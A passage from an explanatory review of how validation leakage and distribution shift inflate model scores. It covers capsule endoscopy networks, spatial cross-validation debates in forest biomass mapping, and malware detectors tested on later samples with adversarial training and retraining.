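Regmi and Jha also tested whether networks learn more from additional recordings than from additional frames of the same ones. They allowed at most 200 training frames per class and varied the maximum number of recordings those frames could come from. With a limit of one or two recordings, some classes had fewer than 200 frames, so the training sets were smaller. With limits of four and eight, both training sets contained 2,010 frames.

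Raising the limit from four recordings to eight improved MCC for 17 of the 19 networks, and the average gain across all 19 was 0.048. DMSNet improved from 0.201 to 0.290 and MaxViT from 0.245 to 0.311. MCC fell by 0.002 or less for the other two, DeiT and SwinV2. One table in the appendix swaps DMSNet's two scores, but the other tables show the higher score with eight recordings.

Only five of the 11 classes had more than four recordings, so the whole gain came from greater variety in those five. The improvement was statistically significant across the 19 networks, but the test treated the networks as independent. If they all trained on the same three random selections of recordings, one lucky selection could have helped many of them at once. It is still plausible that using more recordings helps, so a hospital that can label only 2,000 frames should probably take them from as many recordings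 as possible.

### Recordings from other hospitals

All the recordings in Kvasir-Capsule come from one hospital and one type of capsule. Regmi and Jha therefore tested their networks on CV2024, whose test frames come from a hospital in Delhi. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the best MCC, at only 0.207. DMSNet scored 0.137 and dropped to tenth place.

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the two datasets share only eight classes. Much of the loss probably comes from distribution shift, such as differences in equipment, patients and labelling habits. Since the networks also did poorly on new recordings from the Norwegian hospital, leakage can't be the main reason for the low scores in Delhi.

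Hanson and Jha found that the ranking of networks may not carry over to another hospital. They trained 11 networks on Kvasir-Capsule and compared their ranking there with their rankings on two outside datasets. The rank correlation was 0.191 with CV2024 but 0.700 with Galar, which comes from two clinics in Germany. Even between the two halves of Kvasir-Capsule, the correlation was only moderate, at 0.573. These figures are rough because they are based on 11 networks. The correlation may be higher with Galar because some of its recordings come from the same type of capsule as Kvasir-Capsule.

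## Forest and land maps, and the dispute over spatial validation

A network that sorts capsule endoscopy frames has to work on new patients, so frames from recordings used in training are a poor test. For maps, the right test depends on where people will use the predictions. Ecologists measure trees, soil or animals at scattered places and train a model to predict the values elsewhere. Some of the predictions are for places right next to a measured one, while others are for places hundreds of kilometres away. Researchers disagree about whether to test such models close to their training data or far from it.

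### Forest biomass in central Africa

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees above ground. Climate researchers use such maps to estimate how much carbon forests store. Two widely used maps of the tropics came from models with good validation scores, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues suspected that the usual validation method failed to detect overfitting.

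Ploton and colleagues repeated the usual method with an unusually large set of field data. The data came from inventories of 113 logging concessions in five countries, covering 11.8 million trees. They averaged the plots within each square kilometre and removed unreliable squares, which left 28,225 map pixels with a known biomass. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were nine satellite measurements of reflected light and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

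Biomass was correlated between pixels up to about 120 km apart, and the predictors were correlated over roughly 250 to 500 km. A pixel chosen at random for testing therefore had many similar pixels near it in the training set.

Ploton and colleagues tested the model in three ways. They first used ordinary cross-validation, splitting the pixels at random into ten parts. They then used spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole regions, in this case 44 clusters of pixels up to 150 km across. Finally, they held out single pixels and removed all training pixels within a certain distance of each one, called a buffer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions account for.

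| Test | R² |
|---|---|
| Random split into ten parts | 0.53 |
| Whole regions held out | 0.14 |
| Single pixels, no buffer | 0.50 |
| Single pixels, 50 km buffer | about 0.15 |
| Single pixels, buffer above 100 km | about 0 |

In the random test, the typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. It was 77.5 when whole regions were held out, hardly better than the error of 82 from predicting the average biomass everywhere. Even this regional test was somewhat too easy, because a pixel at the edge of one region can lie close to training pixels in the next region.

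Removing nearby pixels can also remove the only examples of a certain climate, which would make the test unfairly hard. To limit this, Ploton and colleagues tested the model only on pixels whose conditions stayed within the range of the training data that remained at the largest buffer. The model still had almost no skill beyond 100 km.

Statisticians often check a model's errors for spatial autocorrelation, since errors that cluster on the map suggest that the model is missing something. This check would also have failed to reveal the problem, because the errors in the random test showed no such pattern.

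### How neighbouring pixels make a weak model look good

A model can do well in a random test by copying the biomass of the nearest training pixel, like the model that copied the nearest weather reading. Its R² is the square of the correlation between two pixels as far apart as the test pixel and its nearest training pixel. With invented correlations of 0.7 at 2 km, 0.4 at 50 km and zero at 120 km, R² would be 0.49, 0.16 and zero, which is close to the pattern that Ploton and colleagues measured.

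Their random forest was not given coordinates, but its other inputs revealed roughly where each pixel was. When Ploton and colleagues trained a model to predict a pixel's coordinates from the same 36 variables, its typical error was only about 25 km. Because a particular combination of rainfall, temperature and elevation roughly identifies a location, a model can learn what biomass to expect there even if these variables have little to do with biomass.

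A random forest trained on the coordinates alone performed about as well as the full model at every buffer distance, so the satellite and climate data added little beyond location. Ploton and colleagues found a similar result for a published world map of nematode worms. In a random test, the map's model had an R² of 0.86 using 73 predictors, while a model using only coordinates had an R² of 0.80.

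A map made this way can still be accurate between closely spaced plots, where interpolation works well. Ploton and colleagues claim that the two published biomass maps are probably no better than simple interpolation, not that the maps are wrong. They could not test this directly because the makers had not released their training data.

The gap between the two kinds of test can be smaller. In *Spatial Distribution of Carbon Stored in Forests*, a study of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the typical error was 61 tonnes per hectare when the researchers held out individual laser-measured plots and 70 when they held out bands of latitude. The error rose by 15%, compared with 37% in Ploton and colleagues' study.

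### Image networks on farms and in cities

Networks that take whole images as input have even more ways to recognise a place. In 2022, Kattenborn and colleagues studied convolutional networks, the family that includes the ResNets in earlier sections. According to Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, they found that accuracy was substantially inflated when validation and training tiles came from the same image acquisitions.

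Kang's own study uses images from farm machines driving through rice paddies and dry fields in South Korea. The official split keeps each recording within a single set, but separate recordings revisit the same fields, as separate drives in nuScenes revisit the same streets. Kang used GPS tracks to group the recordings into three sites at least 761 m apart and held out a whole site.

The machines carried a colour camera and a near-infrared camera, and Kang wanted to know whether the second was worth buying. The near-infrared camera seemed very useful for finding the edges of paddies on the official split, where its network had an IoU of 0.339 and the colour network only 0.009. With a site held out, the near-infrared network scored 0.015 and the colour network 0.059.

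The two splits use different validation frames, so the held-out site might simply have been harder. To check this, Kang compared two near-infrared networks on the same frames from that site. Neither had trained on those frames, but one had trained on other frames from the site. It scored 0.172, while the network trained only on other sites scored 0.016. Training on frames from the site did not improve the colour network's score. Leakage had therefore favoured the near-infrared camera, and a farmer relying on the official split might have bought one that was little help in new fields. The comparison rests on only 322 frames from four recordings, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

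*CityRep* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe cities, suggests that the density of the data matters. It compared 11 ways of turning satellite images, street photographs, maps and coordinates into lists of numbers that a simple network can use to make predictions. It tested them on eight tasks in eight cities. One version of each test used random splits, and the other held out whole blocks from a 10 by 10 grid of the city.

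Random splits gave higher scores for most methods and tasks and changed the ranking of the methods. The increase was largest for densely sampled quantities such as population, for which London has about 266,000 data points, and smaller for economic output, for which it has about 3,000. When data are denser, the nearest training point is closer to each test point, so interpolation helps more. Scores rose especially sharply for some methods based on coordinates.

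Holding out whole blocks did not remove all the advantage of knowing a location. Fine-particle pollution varies smoothly across a city, so nearby blocks have similar levels. With blocks held out, coordinates alone still predicted pollution levels with an average R² of 0.49, second only to the best method's 0.57.

Accuracy can also drop under a blocked split for reasons other than leakage. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026) trained five networks to label land use in satellite images. Mean IoU was 0.05 to 0.09 lower when they held out blocks of neighbouring images than when they split the images at random. But one of the three blocks contained almost no river, one of the six classes, and all five networks did worst on that block. Without that block, the difference shrinks to between 0.01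 and 0.03.

Parajuli and colleagues think their comparison understates leakage. They had lost the coordinates of their images and had to form the blocks from export order, so some neighbouring images probably ended up on opposite sides of the split. The true leak could therefore be larger or smaller than their study found.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the method that Ploton and colleagues recommend. They start from what accuracy means for a finished map. If the map has *N* pixels, its typical error is

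$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat z_i-z_i)^2}$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the predicted value for pixel *i* and $z_i$ is the true one. Anyone who could measure every pixel would know this error exactly, however strongly the pixels were correlated.

Researchers can't measure every pixel, but they can estimate a map's accuracy from a probability sample, in which every pixel has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In the simplest version, all pixels have the same chance. Researchers visit the selected places, compare the true values with the map, and average the squared errors. On average over possible samples, the result equals the mean squared error of the whole map. The method requires no assumptions about the model or spatial correlation, and it gives valid confidence intervals.

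Some of the selected pixels will lie next to training plots, and they belong in the test. If 30% of the map lies close to a training plot, about 30% of the sample will too. Excluding these pixels would leave out the part of the map where the model is probably most accurate.

Cross-validation offers no such guarantee, because ecologists rarely choose training plots by probability sampling. Wadoux and colleagues accept that random cross-validation is too optimistic when plots are tightly clustered, but they consider spatial cross-validation worse, because it tests the model only far from its training data and often under conditions it has not seen. A larger buffer makes the test pixels more independent of the training data but forces the model to extrapolate further. Wadoux and colleagues see no proper solution to this conflict.

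They tested their argument on a rectangle of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error over the whole area. They then drew 500 pixels, trained a random forest on them, and estimated its error with four methods. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training pixels.

| Estimation method | Evenly spaced training pixels | Random training pixels | Clustered training pixels |
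|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probability sample | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random cross-validation | Nearly unbiased | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Regions held out | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Single pixels with a 350 km buffer | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic |

I estimate roughly that 500 random training pixels in an area of this size put the average map pixel about 28 km from the nearest training pixel. The buffer did so badly because it tested the model at distances of more than 350 km, which hardly ever occur on the map. It also removed about a quarter of the training data for a test pixel in the middle of the area.

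The experiment may have made the model look more accurate than it would be in a real forest. The map used as the truth was itself the output of a model that used satellite data, so similar satellite data could probably predict it more easily than real biomass. This would affect the size of the errors, but not the argument for probability sampling.

The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Ploton and colleagues' plots lay in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues' experiment also found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered pixels. By either study's reasoning, an R² of 0.53 is probably too high for central Africa's forests as a whole. The studies disagree about whether a value near zero is too low.

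### A benchmark where neighbours made no clear difference

Training data close to the test data do not always help. For *Fields of The World*, Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) collected satellite images of farmland in 24 countries to train models to outline fields. They cut the images into square patches 1,536 m wide, grouped these into three-by-three blocks, and assigned whole blocks to training, validation or test.

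A patch on the edge of a test block can touch a training patch, but the one in the middle cannot. If closeness to training data inflated the scores, models should score higher on the patches that touch training data. Kerner and colleagues compared the two groups, found no statistically significant difference in any country, and concluded that autocorrelation was not influencing their test results.

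This is plausible for outlining fields, because the edge of a field is usually visible in the image and the edges in one patch are little help in finding those in the next. Biomass is different, because dense forest looks much the same from above whatever its biomass, while the biomass of a neighbouring plot is a good guide.

But the test could have missed an effect. Even the middle patches were only about 1.5 km from the nearest training patch, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy 50 km away. The test could also easily miss a difference of several points in IoU, because it used so few middle patches. About a tenth of the 70,462 patches are for testing, and one in nine of those is a middle patch, which leaves roughly 30 per country on average.

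### Accuracy on the map and accuracy in new areas

Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, argues that both sides can be right because they measure different things. Wadoux and colleagues want to know the average error over one particular map, while Ploton and colleagues want to know how well a model predicts in places far from its training data.

In central Africa, the typical error was about 57 tonnes per hectare very close to training pixels. At 50 km, the R² of 0.15 corresponds to an error of about 76, and beyond 100 km the error was about 82. The table combines these three errors for four imaginary maps by averaging their squares.

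| Map | Pixels very close to training data | Pixels about 50 km away | Pixels over 100 km away | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densely sampled area | 100% | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| Area with some gaps | 60% | 30% | 10% | 66 |
| Mostly unsampled area | 10% | 30% | 60% | 78 |
| New region | 0% | 0% | 100% | 82 |

If the training plots are clustered, random cross-validation gives an estimate of about 57 for all four maps, and a buffer of more than 100 km gives about 82. Each estimate is right for only one of the maps, as Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition for unbiased validation implies.

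Ploton and colleagues therefore go too far when they call random validation "inherently invalid in a geospatial context". Wadoux and colleagues are right about maps of a sampled area, but their argument does not rule out spatial validation for models used elsewhere. Kang points out that a farm machine in a new field faces the conditions that Wadoux and colleagues consider too pessimistic. So does a car in a new city, which is the case the far split for driving data is meant to test. A probability sample of the old fields or streets would not help the engineer, who would need a sample of the new ones.

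Nowosad and Meyer (2026) describe a consensus that an independent probability sample is the best way to measure the accuracy of a map of a fixed area. They also report that researchers still do not agree on what to do when no such sample is available, which is the usual situation. Wadoux and several of his co-authors have also worked on this problem, in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022).

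### Matching validation distances to prediction distances

Milà and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2022. Instead of making the validation distances as short or as long as possible, their method makes them similar to the distances over which the model will have to predict. It works in four steps:

1. For every place on the planned map, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
2. For every training point, measure the distance to the nearest other training point. This is how far the model would have to predict in ordinary cross-validation that leaves out one point at a time.
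3. If the distances in cross-validation are too short, remove some neighbours of the held-out points from training until the two sets of distances have a similar distribution.
4. Train and test the model with these neighbours removed, and average the errors.

For the map with some gaps in the table above, about 60% of the test points would be very close to training data, 30% about 50 km away and 10% more than 100 km away. The estimated error would then be about 66, the correct value for that map. If the training points already cover the map evenly, the method removes few or no neighbours, and the result is close to that of ordinary cross-validation.

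To use the method, the researcher must know in advance where people will use the model. The method also works only if the training points are spread widely enough to match the longest prediction distances. With points from a single valley, the researcher cannot test how a model will do 500 km away, whichever points they remove.

For early stopping, an engineer could likewise choose validation images whose distances from the training images match those expected in use. The studies in this section all used ordinary training, so it is an open question how well such a validation set would reveal robust overfitting.

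### The area of applicability

A mountain 10 km from the nearest training plot may have a climate absent from the training data, while a forest 300 km away may have conditions similar to those in the data. Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability, introduced in 2021, therefore uses the distance between conditions rather than geographic distance. Rolf recommends reporting such areas alongside accuracy.

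The method puts all predictors on a common scale and gives more weight to those that matter most to the model. For each new place, it then calculates a dissimilarity index:

$$\text{DI}=\frac{\text{distance to the most similar training point}}{\text{average distance between training points}}$$

Both distances are differences in predictor values, not kilometres. The researcher also calculates the index for each training point, using only training points from other cross-validation folds. The limit is the largest of these values, excluding outliers. New places with an index below the limit form the area of applicability, where the researcher expects the cross-validation error to hold.

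Suppose the average distance between training points is 2.0 and the limit on the index is 0.6. A new place at a distance of 0.8 from its most similar training point has an index of 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4, so it lies inside the area. At a distance of 3.0, the index is 1.5 and the place lies outside. Mapmakers can shade places outside the area grey instead of showing predictions that nobody has been able to check.

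With random folds, most training points have a very similar point in another fold, so the limit is low and the area is small. Holding out whole regions raises the limit and enlarges the area, but usually also raises the expected error. A researcher therefore has to take the area and the error from the same folds.

Similar conditions do not guarantee accurate predictions either. Ploton and colleagues' test pixels had climate, terrain and satellite values within the range of the training data, but the model still failed beyond 100 km. The dissimilarity index is stricter than this range check because it requires a single training point that is similar in all the important predictors at once. But it still assumes that places with similar predictor values have similar biomass, which was hardly true in central Africa. Since the biomass data are public, researchers could test whether the model's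 error stays near the cross-validation error throughout the area the method marks as safe.

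## Malware detectors hardened by adversarial training and tested on later samples

A malware detector learns from files that analysts have already labelled and then has to judge files that appear later. A realistic test therefore uses older files for training and newer ones for testing, which is a blocked split by date. Testing a map on randomly chosen plots can be fair, because people use some of its predictions right next to measured plots.

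### How a random split lets a detector learn from the future

Much malware belongs to families, which are groups of closely related programs. If a family first appears in June 2016, a detector trained on apps from 2014 has had no examples of it. But a random split of apps from 2014 to 2016 puts some of the family in the training set and some in the test set, so the detector only has to recognise variants of programs it was trained on. Video datasets have the same problem when neighbouring frames of a recording are split between the training and test sets.

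*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps. It tested Drebin, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps and added DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

The table gives F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with recall *R*, the share of malware that the detector flags:

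$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Apps from | Detector | F1, random ten-fold cross-validation | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2014–2018 | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Leakage explains only part of the difference. The random split also leaves out most of the distribution shift between training and use, and it gives the detector more training apps. Users will face that shift, so the last column is the better guide to the performance they will get.

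### Three rules and a score for accuracy over time

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by system functions that did not exist when the older apps came out.
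3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They call a violation of the third rule "spatial bias", though it has nothing to do with geography. Suppose a detector flags 80% of malware and 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 malicious and 45 harmless apps, so precision is 64% and F1 is 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 malicious and 5 harmless apps, and F1 rises to 0.89, although the detector hasn't changed. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

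Breaking the second rule can distort scores in either direction. It raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 on the first collection but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 on the larger one.

To summarise accuracy over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT). They divide the test period into *N* slots, usually months, and calculate the score *f* separately for each:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(x_k)+f(x_{k+1})}{2}$$

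If F1 is 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 in four successive months, AUT is (0.65 + 0.45 + 0.35)/3, or about 0.48. This is an average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others.

The same rules apply to validation data. Pendlebury and colleagues used validation apps newer than the training apps to tune the share of malware in the training set. An engineer who uses early stopping could choose a checkpoint in the same way.

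### Which date to use

Detectors can still rank differently in tests that follow these rules. Over 2015 and 2016, a deep network using Drebin's features had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin. In Kan and colleagues' test, which ran to 2018 and used fewer features, Drebin did better.

In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) call one cause of such disagreements "temporal luck", where a single split into training and test periods may happen to suit a detector. They recommend averaging results over several splits. They also compared two collections of apps from the same years that both followed the three rules, and all five detectors scored consistently higher on the same collection.

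The collections used different types of date. The date inside an app's code is unreliable because attackers can change it and newer development tools leave it out. The date an app was first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, is also a poor guide to when it reached users. For malware published on Google Play in 2023, these dates matched the publication dates no better than random later dates did. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend using publication dates.

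Using publication dates also correctly handles old malware that reappears, which industry partners told Chow and colleagues still happens years later. A deployed detector will encounter some familiar programs, so including a few in the test set is not leakage. The test is too easy only if it contains a larger share of them than users will encounter.

### The size of the drift without attacks

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) followed the decline over a longer period, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. The researchers trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping the last month of each year for testing. The table gives results in per cent for LightGBM, a decision-tree method, which had the highest F1 in the training years.

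| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 1.9 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 1.3 |

Almost all of the decline in scores came from missed malware. Scores partly recovered between 2019 and 2022, then dropped again in 2024.

Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, which breaks TESSERACT's third rule. If 10% of the apps were malware and the error rates stayed the same, F1 in the training years would be about 88 instead of 97.5. The later scores would change much less, because the detector's main problem was missing malware, and it flagged few harmless apps. They also seem to have selected the detector's features using apps from every year, so even this test may have used some information from the future.

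### Adversarial training and retraining over three years

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, measured accuracy over time and resistance to attack together. They used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, sorted by publication date; 10% were malware. They trained seven types of detector on apps from 2021 and again on apps from 2022, and repeated every experiment with ten random starts.

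Their clean score is the AUT of F1 on unaltered apps, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the two training years. Attack success is the share of correctly detected malware that the detector no longer flags after an attacker alters it, also averaged over time. The attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the detector. The baseline detector has no adversarial training or later updates.

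| Method | Clean score over time | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.7 | 99.9 |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2 |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training, then robust monthly retraining | 49.0 | 0.6 |

All the clean scores are low. A detector that flagged every app as malware would score about 18, because its recall would be 100% and its precision 10%.

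Monthly retraining adds 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector is unsure about them. It raised the clean score by 23 points but barely reduced attack success. Adversarial training did the opposite. Only the retrained detector received labels from the later months, so comparing 29.5 with 49.8 doesn't show which method makes better use of the same data.

When McFadden and colleagues simply combined the two methods, attack success rose to about 20%, probably because the new training apps did not include attacked versions. Robust retraining, which adds attacked versions of each month's malware, kept attack success below 1%, and its clean score was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary retraining.

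Adversarial training lowered the seven detectors' average F1 in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8. Over the whole period, however, four of the seven had higher clean scores with adversarial training than without it. Training on attacked versions of samples may have made these detectors rely less on details that soon went out of date.

### What a low attack success rate leaves out

Malware that a detector misses without any attack does not count towards attack success. If recall is *R* and attack success is *A*, the share of all malware that the detector still catches under attack is

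$$R\,(1-A)$$

A detector's robust accuracy on malware is the share of malicious apps it catches under attack. If it catches 300 of 1,000 such apps and attack success is 0.1%, it still catches about 300 under attack, but the other 700 get through unmodified. McFadden and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 63.8% for malware from 2022, so these misses are substantial.

The near-zero rates also depend on the threat model. The three-year test used the same attacks throughout. In a separate test of adversarially trained detectors, the attack success rate averaged 9.9% for the attack used in training and 16.3% for a different attack, which reached 51.2% against one detector.

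In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against only half of the changes an attacker could make. Attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker was limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when the attacker could use all of them. Retraining for robustness would therefore have to cover new kinds of attack as well as new malware.

### Whether robustness carried over from older samples

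A detector can also adapt to new malware by learning features that are similar in old and new files. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied such a detector for Windows, which converts each file into an image and classifies it with an 18-layer ResNet. The detector trained on older malware from March to May 2024. For each test month from August to December, it also trained on 500 labelled files, both malicious and harmless, from the month before.

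Li and colleagues hardened the detector against two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. They applied PGD to the image with a limit of 2/255, although an altered image may not correspond to a working program. MalGuise produces altered programs that still work. They trained some versions of the detector on attacked samples from the newer month only, and others on attacked samples from both periods.

The table gives averages in per cent. Clean detection is the share of unaltered malware that the detector catches when its threshold allows false alarms on 0.5% to 2% of harmless files. The last column applies the formula above.

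| Attack | Attacked samples in training | Attack success | Clean detection | Estimated detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 100.0 | 70.3 | 0 |
| PGD | Newer only | 28.6 | 68.4 | 49 |
| PGD | Older and newer | 3.2 | 66.6 | 64 |
| MalGuise | None | 12.9 | 70.3 | 61 |
| MalGuise | Newer only | 5.1 | 70.0 | 66 |
| MalGuise | Older and newer | 3.2 | 31.3 | 30 |

Training on attacked older samples helped greatly against PGD. Against MalGuise, it gave the lowest attack success but also by far the lowest detection under attack, because the detector now missed most malware even without an attack. The estimates of detection under attack are probably somewhat too high, since Li and colleagues measured attack success only on malware that all nine of their detectors had caught, which is likely the easiest to detect.

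The paper attributes the poor MalGuise result to alterations so specific to each program that they teach the detector little about newer files. Alternatively, the detector may have become worse at recognizing ordinary malware, because attacked programs seem to have replaced all the unaltered malware in this last stage of training. Training on a mixture of attacked and unaltered older files would test this second explanation.

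Every hardened version trained on some attacked newer samples, so the study doesn't show whether robustness learned from older samples alone would carry over to newer ones. McFadden and colleagues' adversarially trained detectors provide a closer test because they trained on no later samples. The fixed attacks still almost never succeeded on later malware that the detectors otherwise detected.

PGD fooled the detectors trained against MalGuise every time, and training detectors against PGD did not consistently protect them against MalGuise.

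### Drift and robust overfitting

Li and colleagues use the term "robustness overfitting" for detectors that become fitted to one size of attack. Robust overfitting is a different problem that develops as training continues against an unchanged attack. When their detectors trained against PGD with a limit of 2/255 were tested with a limit of 8/255, between 76% and 100% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues trained every model for 30 epochs and reported results only for the finished models, so their results cannot show whether robust overfitting occurred.

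McFadden and colleagues tracked attack success over 15 rounds of adversarial training. Attack success on later malware fell as the rounds went on, so there was no sign of robust overfitting from one round to the next. But each round added new attacked samples, and a growing training set is harder to memorise. They did not report how robust accuracy changed on the training malware.

Drift can also make a detector easier to attack without robust overfitting. McFadden and colleagues attacked detectors that had not been adversarially trained, this time without access to the detectors' inner workings. The attack success rate was 70.0% on malware from the training year, 78.7% on malware from the following year, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. Image models also lose robust accuracy on images unlike their training data, even if training stopped at the best checkpoint.

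To separate the two effects, researchers would have to attack every checkpoint of a training run using three sets of malware: the training samples, families held out from the same months, and samples from later months. If robust accuracy rose on the training samples but fell on the held-out families, the detector would be overfitting. If it fell only on the later samples, the more likely cause would be that what the detector learned late in training was less useful for newer malware.
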